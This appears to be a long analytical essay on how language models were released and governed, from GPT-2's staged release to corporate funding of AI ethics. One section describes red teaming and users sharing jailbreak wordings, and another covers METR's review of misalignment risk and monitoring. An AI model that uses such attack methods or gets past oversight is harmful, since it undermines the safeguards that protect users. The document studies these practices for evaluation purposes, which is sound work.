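| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
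| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's effects and a template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI also let four research groups study the unpublished versions. Under its standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, but it would judge those grounds itself.

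Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later test without this selection, readers rated the credibility of stories from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away.

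OpenAI took the small gap in scores between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full model. This was a fair judgement about that one step. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version published in May, and a company that compares each model only with the last one it released can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and found that they produced consistent propaganda for each cause. OpenAI meanwhile built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 per cent of the time. It concluded that this was too low for use on its own, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, of which a program wrote 10,000, and the detector is right about 95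 per cent of posts of either kind:

generated posts flagged: 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500

human posts flagged: 0.05 × 990,000 = 49,500.

Five out of six flagged posts would come from people. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the bottom of the range OpenAI thought a working system would need, about nine out of ten would come from the program.

OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. It found no working tools for misusing GPT-2, but some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May. The company thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted this discussion. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

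Releasing the model in stages by size did little about bias. OpenAI's staff read at least 100 continuations of each test phrase and found, for instance, that the model usually described a "criminal" as a man. They saw no significant difference in bias about sex, race or religion between the two largest versions, and the smaller of the two was public by August.

### The argument over withholding it

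Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the day after the announcement that academic specialists in language software had reacted mostly with irritation. Many thought the model was unremarkable and that OpenAI had withheld it for publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in a blog post reproduced on Zeus News that it was good, ordinary work of a kind that dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing. Another researcher complained, in a message quoted by The Next Web, that journalists had seen the results early while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

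Hugh Zhang made a more general case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished technologies that destroy, such as engineered viruses, from technologies that deceive, such as photo editing. He argued that knowing about a virus doesn't protect anybody from it, but a public that knows about Photoshop stops trusting photographs. He concluded that governments should restrict access to destructive technologies, while researchers should make deceptive ones as widely known as possible. If OpenAI needed a short delay, Zhang wanted it to commit to a release date.

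Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, disagreed in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He argued that people can learn to doubt photographs because they mostly communicate in words, but have nothing to fall back on if they have to doubt words too. He worried less about long fake articles than about thousands of short comments that made an unpopular cause look popular. Readers who know that such comments exist still can't tell which ones they are. Zelikman accepted that somebody would soon copy GPT-2, but thought researchers should use a model that could do limited damage to practise restraint.

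Lipton was roughly right about how easily others could build the model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. But none of them had published a full-sized version, which weakened his claim that withholding it was pointless. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained one and decided against releasing it after talking to other researchers. His copy turned out to perform worse than the original. The makers of a similar model called Grover also held back their larger versions at first. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, arguing in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce.

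The six months before that release are the best evidence that OpenAI influenced other laboratories, but the evidence that it prevented harm is much weaker. If no misuse of a model is reported, the delay may have worked, the model may have been harmless, or the misuse may have gone undetected. No known disaster followed the full release in November, which favours the critics' view of this model. OpenAI could still have been sincere about the danger while enjoying the attention, and Lipton himself thought both sides might have a point.

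Independent control of the process would have eased some of the suspicion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors could then publish embarrassing results without worrying that the company would deny them access to its next model, a protection OpenAI's partners did not have in 2019.

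### GPT-3 and access without a copy

OpenAI concluded in its report on GPT-2 that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. For its next model, GPT-3, the company chose something closer to central access licensing. It described the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020, and in June it invited selected customers to send text to the model over the internet and receive its replies. OpenAI reviewed applications built with the model before developers could launch them to the public. It kept a waiting list for access until November 2021, and did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025.

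OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model. Sales would pay for research, few customers had the computers to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off access. Only the last reason is about safety. Restricting access protected both the public and OpenAI's product, so outsiders could not tell which mattered more to the company, as Brundage and colleagues had warned.

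In 2021 OpenAI found that some players of the text game *AI Dungeon* were using GPT-3 to generate sexual stories about children, and it made the game's developer intervene. Central control of the model made this possible, since OpenAI could not have intervened if the developer had been running its own copy. But stopping abuse also depended on monitoring what people wrote, and players objected to moderators reading their private stories. The filter that the developer introduced also blocked innocent lines, reportedly including one about an 8-year-old laptop.

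Hosted access also let OpenAI see misuse more clearly than monitoring forums had. In May 2024 it reported that it had shut down accounts belonging to five covert propaganda campaigns, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None appeared to have gained a much larger audience by using its models. OpenAI had correctly predicted this use when it released GPT-2, but the effect was smaller than it had feared.

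Other groups also published models as large as GPT-3. An international collaboration released BLOOM in July 2022, 26 months after OpenAI's paper, under a licence that forbade certain uses. OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 had lasted about four times as long as its lead with GPT-2. A leak can also abruptly end a partial release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later.

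### The stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors asked whether language models could be too big. The paper, which was at the centre of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, made several separate arguments, some of which have held up better than others.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that developers should consider the environmental impact before training a model, especially because the people who would suffer most from climate change were unlikely to benefit from English-language software. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, later calculated that the actual search had emitted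 about 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate was nearly 90 times too high. However, they also calculated that training GPT-3, a much larger model, had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure.

The argument about data has held up better. Bender and her co-authors argued that a large dataset isn't necessarily representative. For example, OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages from links that Reddit users liked, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make a dataset even less representative. One widely used dataset excluded any page containing a word from a list of obscenities, which removed pornography but also some pages where gay people wrote about their own lives. The paper recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document. Companies did the opposite, and training data is now one of the subjects they disclose least about.

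The title comes from the claim that a language model joins word sequences it has seen, based on how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning". Stochastic means governed by chance. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any text, and so trust fluent nonsense. Cornell's readers had done this when they explained away GPT-2's mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

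The parrot metaphor, however, was a misleading guide to what models would be able to do. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 final answers right and in some cases exposed errors in the human solutions. The calculations were unpublished, so it could not have found the answers in its training text. Developers have also moved away from the text-only training that Bender and her co-authors had in mind, and now reward models for correct results as well as training them to predict words. A philosopher can still deny that such a model understands physics, but anyone assessing its risks has to plan for its correct answers either way. A company that expected a model only to repeat patterns from its training text would not have looked for dangerous skills.

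### DeepMind's list of 21 risks

DeepMind tried to put all these concerns into one scheme. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues collected risks from research on ethics, safety, linguistics, race and gender, from campaign groups and news reports, and from their own experience. They sorted the risks into six areas by how the harm comes about.

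| Area | Risks | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model accurately reproduces unjust or abusive language | It defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | 3 | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | It repeats somebody's personal details |
| Misinformation | 3 | The model treats false statements as probable | It gives bad medical or legal advice |
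| Malicious uses | 4 | Somebody sets out to do harm with it | Personalised fraud on a large scale |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | The model converses like a person | A user trusts it too much or confides in it |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Wide use helps some groups more than others | Writers and artists lose income |

Sorting risks by cause is useful because the cause often suggests a remedy. A developer can reduce leaks of personal details by removing them from the training text, but that won't deter a fraudster. Weidinger and colleagues also warned that a remedy for one risk can make another worse. For instance, filtering out toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups, the same problem as with the list of obscenities.

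"Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models" (2022) labelled a risk "observed" if there was already good evidence of it, and "anticipated" if researchers still had to establish whether and when it would occur. It classed stereotypes and exclusionary definitions as observed. In one experiment it cites, GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases. The paper listed malicious uses, including fraud and help with cyberattacks, as anticipated, and several have happened since. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations.

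The labels record the available evidence, which depends partly on how easy a risk is to study. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes in an afternoon, whereas successful fraudsters hide what they do. The labels therefore made discrimination look more real than crime. A reader could easily mistake them for a ranking of importance, but Weidinger and colleagues did not rank the 21 risks by likelihood or severity. The hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex did rank risks that way for a single model, though much of its ranking was guesswork.

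DeepMind's team, which worked on the list from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, left out the conditions of workers who label training data, models that handle pictures as well as text, and dangers that depended on abilities several years away. The team called the list a starting point and expected to update it. Excluding those future dangers kept the list close to the evidence, but a company that used it as a complete checklist would have had no reason to test for abilities that models were about to acquire.

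Other researchers adopted the scheme because it was broad. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) uses it to sort the concerns that language researchers describe in their papers. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks gathered from many earlier lists, used a later version as its starting framework. Shared headings make studies easier to compare, but a gap in the original can carry over into later work unless somebody adds the missing heading.

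### Red teaming

Red teaming is a way to look for the problems on lists of risks. Testers talk to a model and try to make it produce something harmful, such as abuse, private information or instructions for a crime. The developer then trains the model to refuse, adds a filter or delays the release, and the testers try again.

By 2022 laboratories were trying to provoke harmful answers from language models on a large scale. Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used one language model to write test questions for another, and a third program to pick out offensive answers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports tens of thousands of such answers. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired people to attack models, and published 38,961 of their attempts with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). The team found that models trained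 on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types tested showed no such trend. The two methods complement each other because people can invent new attacks and a program can try a known one thousands of times.

Red teaming is good at finding faults and bad at proving that there are none left. If testers try n typical requests and see no failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is

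3 / 3,000 = 0.1 per cent.

A model that fails in one conversation in 1,000 could still produce 10,000 failures a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. Attackers also try unusual requests until they find a wording that works and then share it, as ChatGPT users did within days of its launch on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to anyone who registered, without first limiting it to a few research partners.

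### Counting OpenAI's words

OpenAI's vocabulary changed as the models spread. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from the company's website, from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of them (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it only once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. Use of terms for safety and risk rose steeply after 2022.

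| Term | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

OpenAI's research publications used the language of ethics more often, in 31 of 180 cases. Two of the three publications that used it most, including the 2018 report on malicious use, had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners and readers encourage such language.

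The counts are good evidence of how OpenAI chose to present itself but weaker evidence of what it worked on, because an article can discuss an ethical problem without using the word "ethics". OpenAI's announcement of the full GPT-2 model, for example, covers racial, sexual and religious bias but never mentions ethics. The counts also include unrelated uses of words. "Policy" peaked in 2017 because it is the technical name in reinforcement learning for a program's rule of behaviour, and some uses of "safety" in 2019 came from the name of a piece of test software.

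The counts are also raw totals, so they rise when a company publishes more or longer articles. The yearly figures for ethics add up to 16, but the description of the articles implies at least 21 mentions. The ethics row may therefore count articles while the other rows count words, which would exaggerate the contrast. Adjusting for these problems would be unlikely to close a gap as wide as 7 against 687.

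Wilfley and colleagues' counts don't establish the significant ethics washing they say they found. Ethics washing requires a company to talk about ethics, and OpenAI hardly did. It may have used "safety" to improve its image instead, but showing that would require comparing its promises about safety with its conduct.

### Restricted release and outside review in 2026

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Anthropic said the model was much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. This was close to the responsible disclosure that Brundage and colleagues had recommended. It had a clearer purpose than the GPT-2 delay, because the organisations could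 repair their software, while there was no similar way to make the public less credulous.

The danger was also better documented than in 2019, when critics could read GPT-2's samples and mock its four-horned unicorns. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them. On 9 June, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

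Delaying a model's release helps only if someone uses the time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of AI-discovered flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 had been fixed and 4,866 more were with the software's maintainers. Some of those reports were presumably recent, but flaws were clearly being found faster than they were being fixed. Epoch AI estimated in October that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity, about as long as the gap between GPT-2's announcement and the first public copy of the full-sized model.

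Outside assessment has changed more than release has. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

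METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. OpenAI's partners in 2019 studied what other people might do with a model that wrote plausible news stories, whereas METR had to judge what a model might do by itself. METR's reassurance depends on the models' limited abilities, which every new release is meant to extend.

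## Corporate funding and the dispute over motives

From 2016, large technology companies funded much of the AI ethics work done outside their own offices, including through university grants, research institutes and conferences. Critics said the companies were paying for a friendly debate to avoid new laws. Defenders answered that somebody had to pay for the research, and that companies had sometimes acted on ethical advice at a cost to themselves.

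### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a joint non-profit organisation. DeepMind (2016), a co-founder, hoped it would improve public understanding and work out best practices on ethical problems. The companies pledged an undisclosed sum over several years to what was supposed to be a "fiercely independent" body, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. They also said they would not use it for lobbying, at least for the moment, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*. Apple joined in January 2017.

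Companies pay membership dues to the Partnership on AI, and foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have added grants. The partnership's *Transparency and Governance* describes the main safeguard, which is that companies' primary contributions go to general costs and not to chosen projects. Amazon therefore can't direct its dues to one study and away from another, but it can leave and stop paying dues if it dislikes the work as a whole. In December 2025, eight of the 17 directors worked for companies, and the chair came from Apple.

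The Partnership's useful work includes a public database of harmful AI incidents, launched in 2020, and later guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models. It also opposed using risk scores like COMPAS in pretrial decisions, but it took no position on whether anybody should use face recognition.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role", and that it had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society groups systematically. It also wanted bans on some technologies, including face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would agree.

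Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation's programmes were only two years old. She told VentureBeat (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020) that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their membership. Her examples included Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes, but she would not name the companies involved in her examples on fairness and transparency.

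Courts bought risk scores from specialists such as Northpointe, whereas Amazon and Microsoft sold face recognition. An organisation that avoided criticising its funders' products would take these positions, but so would one that needed broad agreement among members that also included civil liberties groups campaigning for bans. Either way, Access Now had little chance of getting what it wanted. Non-profit groups made up more than half of the members by then, but their majority would have been little help if the companies could block a decision by disagreeing.

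### Money for universities

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. Both sides said the institute would be independent. That December, German journalists who had seen the agreement reported that Facebook was paying in yearly instalments and could stop paying. Nobody has shown that Facebook used this power, but a director who needs next year's instalment has a reason to avoid offending the company, even without direct pressure.

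Amazon chose a more independent arrangement. In March 2019 it and the US National Science Foundation, a government agency, announced that they would each put up to $10 million into research on fairness in AI. The agency's usual reviewers would choose the projects without Amazon's involvement. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected in *Nature* that Amazon could still promote the projects that suited it. The company had also helped choose the research topic, so a researcher with a method for equalising error rates was a more obvious candidate for the money than one who wanted to study whether Amazon should sell face recognition to the police at all.

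### Counting the professors

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to measure how far such funding reached. They recorded whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
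|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Abdalla and Abdalla stress the last figure, and writers on the subject often repeat it. However, it is the same as the figure for AI professors in general, so it is not evidence that companies singled out ethicists. It is also uncertain, because 16 of the 49 cases are unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 39 per cent (19 of 49), if none of those 16 had company money, to 71 per cent (35 of 49), if all of them did.

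Counting past jobs, internships and support during graduate study raises the share among ethics researchers to 32 of the 33 known cases, compared with 84 per cent of all the professors. This is a very broad test, because a summer internship twenty years ago counts as much as a large grant last year. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he once interned at Google, so he would meet it too. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn against generalising from the four universities, which are among the richest in the field.

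Their counts can also be too low. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of company ties in language research, points out that counting authors' employers and grants misses money given to a whole department. A professor with no company grant may still hesitate to annoy the firm that pays for the department's building.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s. In 1954, after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer, the tobacco companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health first. They set up a research council that had spent over $130 million by 1986 and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects and rejected proposals that acknowledged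 that smoking was dangerous. The research they favored included work on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

Historians know the tobacco companies' motives because lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. No comparable files exist for AI. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence people without anybody intending it, and they do not claim that technology companies set out to corrupt research. Google relied on similar reasoning in 2017, when it dismissed a critical report on its payments to academics partly because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group that wrote it.

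The comparison with tobacco has limits, some of which Abdalla and Abdalla concede. Cigarettes kill a large share of the people who use them as intended, whereas AI has many uses and most people think that technology companies have done more good than harm. Tobacco firms also knew about the harm they were hiding. In 2018 nobody had a settled answer about, say, the overall effect of hiring software, so a company could fund research on it because it wanted to find out. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which made their colleagues take conflicts of interest seriously. That reaction may make the comparison useful for teaching, but it isn't evidence about what Google did.

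### What influential papers praised

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and went through more than 3,500 sentences, marking the qualities the authors presented as desirable. Ninety-six papers praised performance and 84 praised efficiency. Only 15 tried to explain how the work met a need in society, only two mentioned that it might do harm, and none mentioned justice or autonomy.

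Company money had meanwhile become normal in AI research. The share of papers with a company author or company funding rose from 45 per cent in 2008–09 to 79 per cent in 2018–19. Over the same period, the share with an author from a big technology firm rose from 13 to 47 per cent.

Birhane and colleagues think the two findings belong together, because praise for scale and accuracy suits the firms with the most computers and data. But their numbers do not show that company money led researchers to stop discussing harm. If it had, the older papers should discuss harm much more often, and only two papers in the whole sample discussed it. Machine-learning researchers seem to have ignored the subject before companies became heavily involved.

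Choosing the most cited papers also exaggerates the companies' presence. Birhane and colleagues cite an automated count that found company authors on about a third of all papers at the two conferences in 2019, compared with 55 per cent in their own recent sample. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) offers an explanation: it found that industry papers receive significantly more citations than academic ones. It also found that industry papers do discuss the social side of technology.

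### A conference and its sponsors

Researchers were most likely to criticise the companies at FAccT, the fairness conference. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that the companies had captured it anyway. Its sponsors in 2021 included DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms.

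Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants by how closely their test results resemble those of an employer's successful staff. Researchers at Northeastern University checked the software against the four-fifths rule, American regulators' 0.8 threshold for hiring, and found it passed. Pymetrics had paid for the audit and set its criteria. Four of the eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the lead researcher sat on the conference's executive committee. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited".

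The paper disclosed the funding and the restrictions, and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues don't show that any result was wrong, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, and they complain that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness. An employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule while using a test that has nothing to do with the job, and a reader of the advertisement would not know that.

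One audit can't show that companies had captured a whole conference, and some evidence suggests they hadn't. FAccT accepted the "stochastic parrots" paper that Google had tried to withdraw, and suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021 after the company fired Margaret Mitchell. By 2022 the conference had introduced more detailed funding disclosures. FAccT's *Sponsorship policy review* (2023) lists the paper by Young and colleagues among the criticisms it considered. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), some participants wanted fewer company researchers among the organisers, while others hoped the conference could find a way for industry to contribute.

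### Choosing the question or changing the answer

A sponsor can influence research by getting a researcher to soften or bury a result, or by choosing the question without interfering with the result. Pymetrics only chose the question, and the tobacco council mostly did the same. The scientists studying pet birds did not have to falsify anything for the industry's lawyers to tell juries that the causes of cancer were uncertain.

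Medical researchers can test whether funding changes findings because many teams study the same drug. Reviews of those trials find that company-funded ones favour the company's product more often. AI ethics has few sets of comparable studies, and *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied the wider effects of sponsorship on conferences in any field. The clearest cases of interference with findings in AI come from inside the companies, such as the Google manager's request for a positive tone. These cases show what managers wanted from employees, but they are not evidence that professors with grants received the same instructions.

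The evidence on choosing questions is better, and the effect can be large even if every result is honest. Suppose that 50 projects ask how to make face recognition equally accurate for everyone, and 50 ask whether the police should use it. A company then pays for 40 more projects of the first kind. If new people do the work, the second question's share falls from 50 per cent to

50 / 140 = 36%.

If half of the 40 grants go to people who drop the second question to take the money, only 30 projects on it remain, and the share is

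30 / 120 = 25%.

In the first case the public gains 40 studies and loses nothing, but in the second it loses 20 studies, and no one will notice the loss because they were never written.

Disclosure works better when funding may have changed a study's results than when it may have kept a study from being done. A reader who knows that Pymetrics paid for an audit, for example, can treat the result with caution. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies, perhaps in departments separate from computer science. This would be expensive and would not give them access to companies' systems. A law can help with access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does by making the largest online platforms share some data with approved researchers.

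### The charge of ethics washing

Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, made the best-known early case against the companies in a 2018 essay on ethics as an escape from regulation. He argued that governments and companies were turning to ethics as an easier option when they could not or would not make law. Because so many lists of principles were available, a company could also choose one it already satisfied. Wagner did not reject ethics outright, but he asked for outside participation, independent oversight, published reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when a company's principles conflict with the law. Few of the companies' schemes would have met all of these conditions.

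Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group, went further in *The Intercept* in December 2019. He distinguished three possible futures: voluntary principles without binding rules, mild laws that require technical adjustments, and strict laws that limit or ban some uses. He argued that companies could accept the first two and had promoted "ethical AI" through universities to prevent the third. His article also includes the complaint that no non-profit member "has any power" in the Partnership on AI.

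Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, had described something similar in Brussels that April. He sat on the European Commission's 52-member expert group and counted only four of its members as ethicists. He and a colleague had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase, and the published guidelines listed only "critical concerns".

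The most persuasive version of the charge doesn't require anybody to lie. In this version, a company hires sincere people, gives them real problems and accepts many of their suggestions. Everyone involved spends years asking how to build a product fairly, and legislators see experts at work and feel less need to ask whether to forbid it. Interviews showing that ethics staff meant well do not refute this charge, because the staff's honesty makes the arrangement more convincing.

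### Three replies

The most obvious reply to Ochigame is that companies themselves asked for regulation. Microsoft asked for a law on face recognition in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in March 2019, and Sundar Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. IBM published proposals the same month. These requests show that the companies did not oppose all law, but Ochigame expected them to support mild rules. A large firm may even welcome moderately expensive ones, since it can afford lawyers that a smaller competitor can't.

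The review boards' refusals are harder to explain as publicity alone. Google turned down lucrative lending software and kept the decision quiet until a reporter asked. Even if its motive was legal caution, the review process stopped the project.

Elettra Bietti, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard Law School, replied on philosophical grounds in a paper at the 2020 fairness conference. She accepted that companies misuse the word "ethics", but thought that some critics had turned to "ethics bashing", treating all moral argument as a corporate trick. Someone who says that the police should not use face recognition is making a moral claim, and has to defend it with moral reasons. Laws need the same scrutiny, because a legislature can pass a bad one. Bietti's point is correct, but it defends moral philosophy and does little to defend companies, because a sound argument does not strengthen the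 position of the employee who makes it.

### Testing the two views

Neither side can read executives' minds, but the two views lead to different expectations about what companies will do.

| Event | If the ethics work was mainly for show | If the commitment was real |
|---|---|---|
| A principle becomes expensive | The company drops or reinterprets it | The company keeps it and accepts the loss |
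| Legislators propose a strict law | The company supports only rules that leave its products alone | The company supports some rules that restrict its own products |
| Competition increases | The company weakens its reviews to move faster | The company keeps its reviews, or asks for limits on everyone |

The record supports the critics' point about expense in the case of Google, which gave up its weapons pledge once keeping it had become costly, but not in the case of Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the business.

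Public lobbying records are limited evidence of what companies wanted from lawmakers. In 2021 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the European Union's lobbying register to calculate that the digital industry was spending €97 million a year on lobbying, with Google, Facebook and Microsoft spending the most. In the United States, OpenSecrets counted 158 organisations lobbying on AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. But American filings do not have to state whether a company supported or opposed a bill, and a company seeking strict rules would also spend money on lobbying.

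In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and asked them not to classify general-purpose models as high-risk. *TIME* published the document in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman had asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

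Most of this fits Ochigame's prediction that companies would accept mild laws and resist strict ones. But independent academics also opposed the Californian bill, and a company can sincerely think a law badly written, so this doesn't prove bad faith. His stronger claim, that voluntary ethics would prevent legislation, fits the evidence less well. Two years after Metzinger's group left red lines out of its guidelines, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which banned the scoring of citizens, one of the uses he had wanted to rule out. The final Act cites the group's guidelines, so in Europe, at least, voluntary principles contributed to the law.

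The critics' best evidence is how companies acted under competitive pressure. After ChatGPT's success, the *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that Google planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews and would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. That April, Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's review team had overruled colleagues who thought its chatbot, Bard, was not ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Even by her account, executives approved the launch after reviewers had found serious problems. Microsoft dismissed the last of its Ethics & Society team in the same period.

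### Amoral drift

Google's refusals in 2020 and hurried launch in 2023 are hard to explain if its principles were either always a pretence or firm. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift" could explain them. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder might refuse if the choice were hers alone, but as one of a million she can't affect the result, so she may as well take the money. Directors who foresee this start polluting before a bid arrives, to keep their jobs.

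*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had tried to protect their missions from shareholders, OpenAI with a non-profit board and Anthropic with a trust that would eventually have the power to choose most of its directors. But both also paid employees and suppliers with shares in future profits. The article calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" because they want profit, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by leaving.

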